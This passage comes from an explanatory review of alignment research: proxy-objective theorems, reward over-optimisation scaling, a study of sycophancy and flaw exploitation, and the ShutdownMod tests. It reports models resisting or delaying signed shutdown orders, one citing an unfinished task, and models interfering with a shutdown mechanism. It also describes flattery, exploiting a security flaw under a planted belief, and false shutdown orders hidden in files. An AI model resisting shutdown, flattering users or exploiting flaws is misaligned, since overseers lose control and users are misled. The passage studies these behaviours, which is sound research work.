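If quiet could not fall below −3, the loss would stop at the third row. If Alice's utility were x + y, each point of comfort would make up for a lost point of quiet, and Rob could keep making this trade forever without making her worse off. The theorem therefore depends on diminishing returns, or something like them, as well as on the missing attribute.

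Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a recommender system. People care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. If those two start at 1 and the others at 7, the total is 16. As the system optimises, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero. A bad proxy can therefore look good at first. But the loss in this example is limited, because pushing well-being below zero would leave less room under the limit of 100 for revenue and engagement.

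The theorem also suggests two remedies. The robot could leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, though this is hard to arrange for attributes nobody has listed. Or the human could keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the human steps in. If the robot may be wasteful, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the human's attempts to change its proxy, so the second remedy requires solving the off-switch problem.

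A proxy that stops rewarding further gains falls outside the theorem. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes replacing a single objective with many requirements, each with a threshold beyond which improvement earns nothing. A self-driving car could then not make up for hitting obstacles by imitating ordinary driving more closely than required. If Rob stopped once comfort reached 1, Alice would be at −3.1 instead of −148.4. But the designers would still have to think of a requirement for quiet, and the paper leaves open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

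### Measurements of over-optimisation

Developers optimise a proxy whenever they train a language model against a reward model fitted to people's ratings. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of this optimisation, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They tracked the gold reward as training moved a system's answers away from the original model's, a difference measured by the KL divergence, K. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward rose roughly in proportion to √K and then fell.

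That rise and fall looks like the recommender example, but the cause seems to be different. The proxy reward models in these experiments were given the same answers as the gold model, so no attribute was hidden from them. They had learned from a limited number of comparisons and made errors, which optimisation then exploited. The experiments also did not approach the theorem's limit of complete optimisation. Picking the best of 600 answers, for instance, gives a K of at most about 5.4. The measurements confirm that optimising a flawed proxy can eventually do harm, but they only resemble this particular theorem's result.

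Aouad and colleagues derive a numerical law from a different toy model, which does concern limited data. Each possible answer has a random quality, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The system sees M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question. The average gain over the original model is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

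The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the system can do no better than pick the best relevant one. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and doubling that limit would take about eight trillion comparisons. Developers can also use the law to decide how far to train, since K should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the data.

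To test this, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and fitted significantly better than linear or plain square-root growth. It also held when they added noise to the labels with the same formula used for the noisily rational human.

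This is the clearest case here of a numerical prediction from a toy model that holds for trained systems, though it confirms only the shape of a curve for one gold model, which stood in for people. The law limits only how much a system can gain, so it predicts that progress will level off, not that training will end in disaster, and the case for disaster still rests on theory. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) adds to that theory with a model in which, according to Aouad and colleagues, an agent choosing among many outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability.

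### Flattery and deception from false beliefs

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, trace some failures of language models to false beliefs about what earns reward. They start with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. An agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Agreeing earns a reward with probability p_S and correcting earns one with probability p_H. The agent wrongly assumes that these probabilities add up to one. It believes that agreeing pays off with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, and it chooses the θ that best fits what it has seen. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, that value is

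θ* = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H)

Suppose agreeing is rewarded 70% of the time and correcting 90%. An agent that always agrees concludes that θ is 0.7, so it thinks correcting would be rewarded only 30% of the time and never tries it. An agent that always corrects concludes that θ is 0.1 and keeps correcting. If the rates are 20% and 30% instead, using either action makes the agent think the other is better, so it keeps switching.

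| Agreeing pays | Correcting pays | Agent with accurate beliefs | Agent with the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 80% | 20% | Agrees | Agrees |
| 70% | 90% | Corrects | Settles on either |
| 20% | 30% | Corrects | Keeps switching |

As with the sign error in Carey's game, the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses, so more evidence cannot correct it.

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on models from six families, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano. They told each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by choosing whether to agree with the user or correct them, and showed it the results of its last ten choices. They ran 50 rounds for each of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H. The models reliably corrected users when only correcting scored well. Some runs got stuck on agreeing when both actions scored well, and the models switched between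 actions most often when both scored badly.

The experiment would have counted against the theory if the models had reliably found the better action in the last two rows of the table. The results are evidence against the view that these models quickly learn the true rewards, but explanations other than the false belief Xu and colleagues propose could also fit them.

An agent that keeps a separate estimate for each action could behave in the same way. Suppose it starts both estimates at 50% and always picks the action with the higher one. If agreeing is rewarded 70% of the time, the agent may never try correcting. If both actions are rarely rewarded, its estimate for the current action soon drops below 50% and it switches. Its memory covers only ten rounds, so it gradually loses the results that made it abandon the first action. This agent has a short memory and does not explore, but it does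 not confuse agreement with honesty. It also produces the same boundary at 50%, so the match is weak evidence for the theory.

A better test would show a model a record in which both actions were rewarded 80% of the time and ask it to predict the next reward for each. A model with the proposed false belief would predict 50% for both if the record contains equal numbers of each action, while a model that estimates each action separately would predict close to 80%.

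In the second experiment, which is about deception, a model can report a security flaw or exploit it. Reporting always earns 10 points. Exploiting earns 100, or loses 100 if the security system catches the model, so it is better only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. The theory predicts that an agent that cannot believe the risk is above 45% will always exploit the flaw, whatever happens to it, and that an agent that cannot believe the risk is below 45% never will.

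The researchers wrote these beliefs into the prompt. They told one version of each model that the risk was below 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". It kept exploiting even when the system almost always caught it. They told another that the risk was above 90%, and it almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. Only a failure to follow instructions could have produced a different result. They told a third version to keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. Under the theory, this agent can persist with either action, so no rate of exploiting would have counted against the theory.

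Xu and colleagues say that their experiments "definitively rule[] out standard equilibrium models" of AI behaviour. The first experiment supports only a weaker claim about short interactions. The second shows that a model will act on a belief it is given, even when the evidence contradicts it. Neither experiment involved training, so neither shows that training produces such beliefs or that such beliefs cause the flattery and deception people see in deployed systems.

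### Questions and orders to stop

In an assistance game, a robot that is unsure what someone wants has a reason to ask. *AssistanceZero* contrasts this with training on human feedback, in which raters usually compare single replies. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A rater who scores only the next reply might give a clarifying question 0 and a correct answer 1, so guessing scores 0.5 on average, more than asking. Over a whole conversation, asking scores nearly 1 because it leads to the correct answer.

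The team suggests training language models on assistance games in which the moves are chat messages and a second model, which is given the user's real task, evaluates the result. The Minecraft experiment doesn't test whether this training would lead to more questions from the assistant, because the players can't talk to each other.

Shutdown is easier to compare with existing tests. Benavoli and colleagues found that when people make mistakes, only an uncertain robot has a reason to defer. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) connects the off-switch game with experiments on language models. It reports that Schlatter and colleagues saw some models interfere with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. It also cautions that choosing to keep running in its own test does not show that a model has a goal of self-preservation.

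*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown orders into records of AI agents at work. It tested seven models 63,000 times on software repairs, command-line tasks and real conversations with developers. The models could check a digital signature to see whether an order came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of the software repair tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the developer conversation tests.

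These low rates suggest that the condition set by Benavoli and colleagues may not apply to language models. Developers train such models to follow instructions, which could make them stop without calculating what the user wants.

The researchers also ran tests without signatures, and others in which they hid a false shutdown order in a file that the model had to read. The results for command-line tasks were:

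| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

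Across command-line tasks and software repairs, removing the signature made failures more common in 12 of 14 comparisons. This fits Neth's version of the off-switch game, in which a robot defers less when the human's answer may be misleading. The researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance. But removing the signature created doubt about who had sent the order, not about what the user wanted. Developers also train models to distrust commands from unknown sources, so a model could react this way without weighing any probabilities. A closer test of the off-switch game would keep every order signed and vary how clearly the user described the task. The game predicts that models would stop more readily when the description was vague.

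Some models kept working even after confirming the signature. In developer conversations, 60.8% of the failures came after a successful check. Kimi K3 delayed one confirmed shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". This resembles the confident Rob, who overrules Alice when he is fairly sure his plan is good for her. If such confidence explained the failures in general, they should become more common as a task nears its end and the model becomes surer of its work. The failure rate did rise in software repairs, from 0.3% early in the record to 1.2% late. But in command-line tasks, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because it called fewer of the later orders suspicious.
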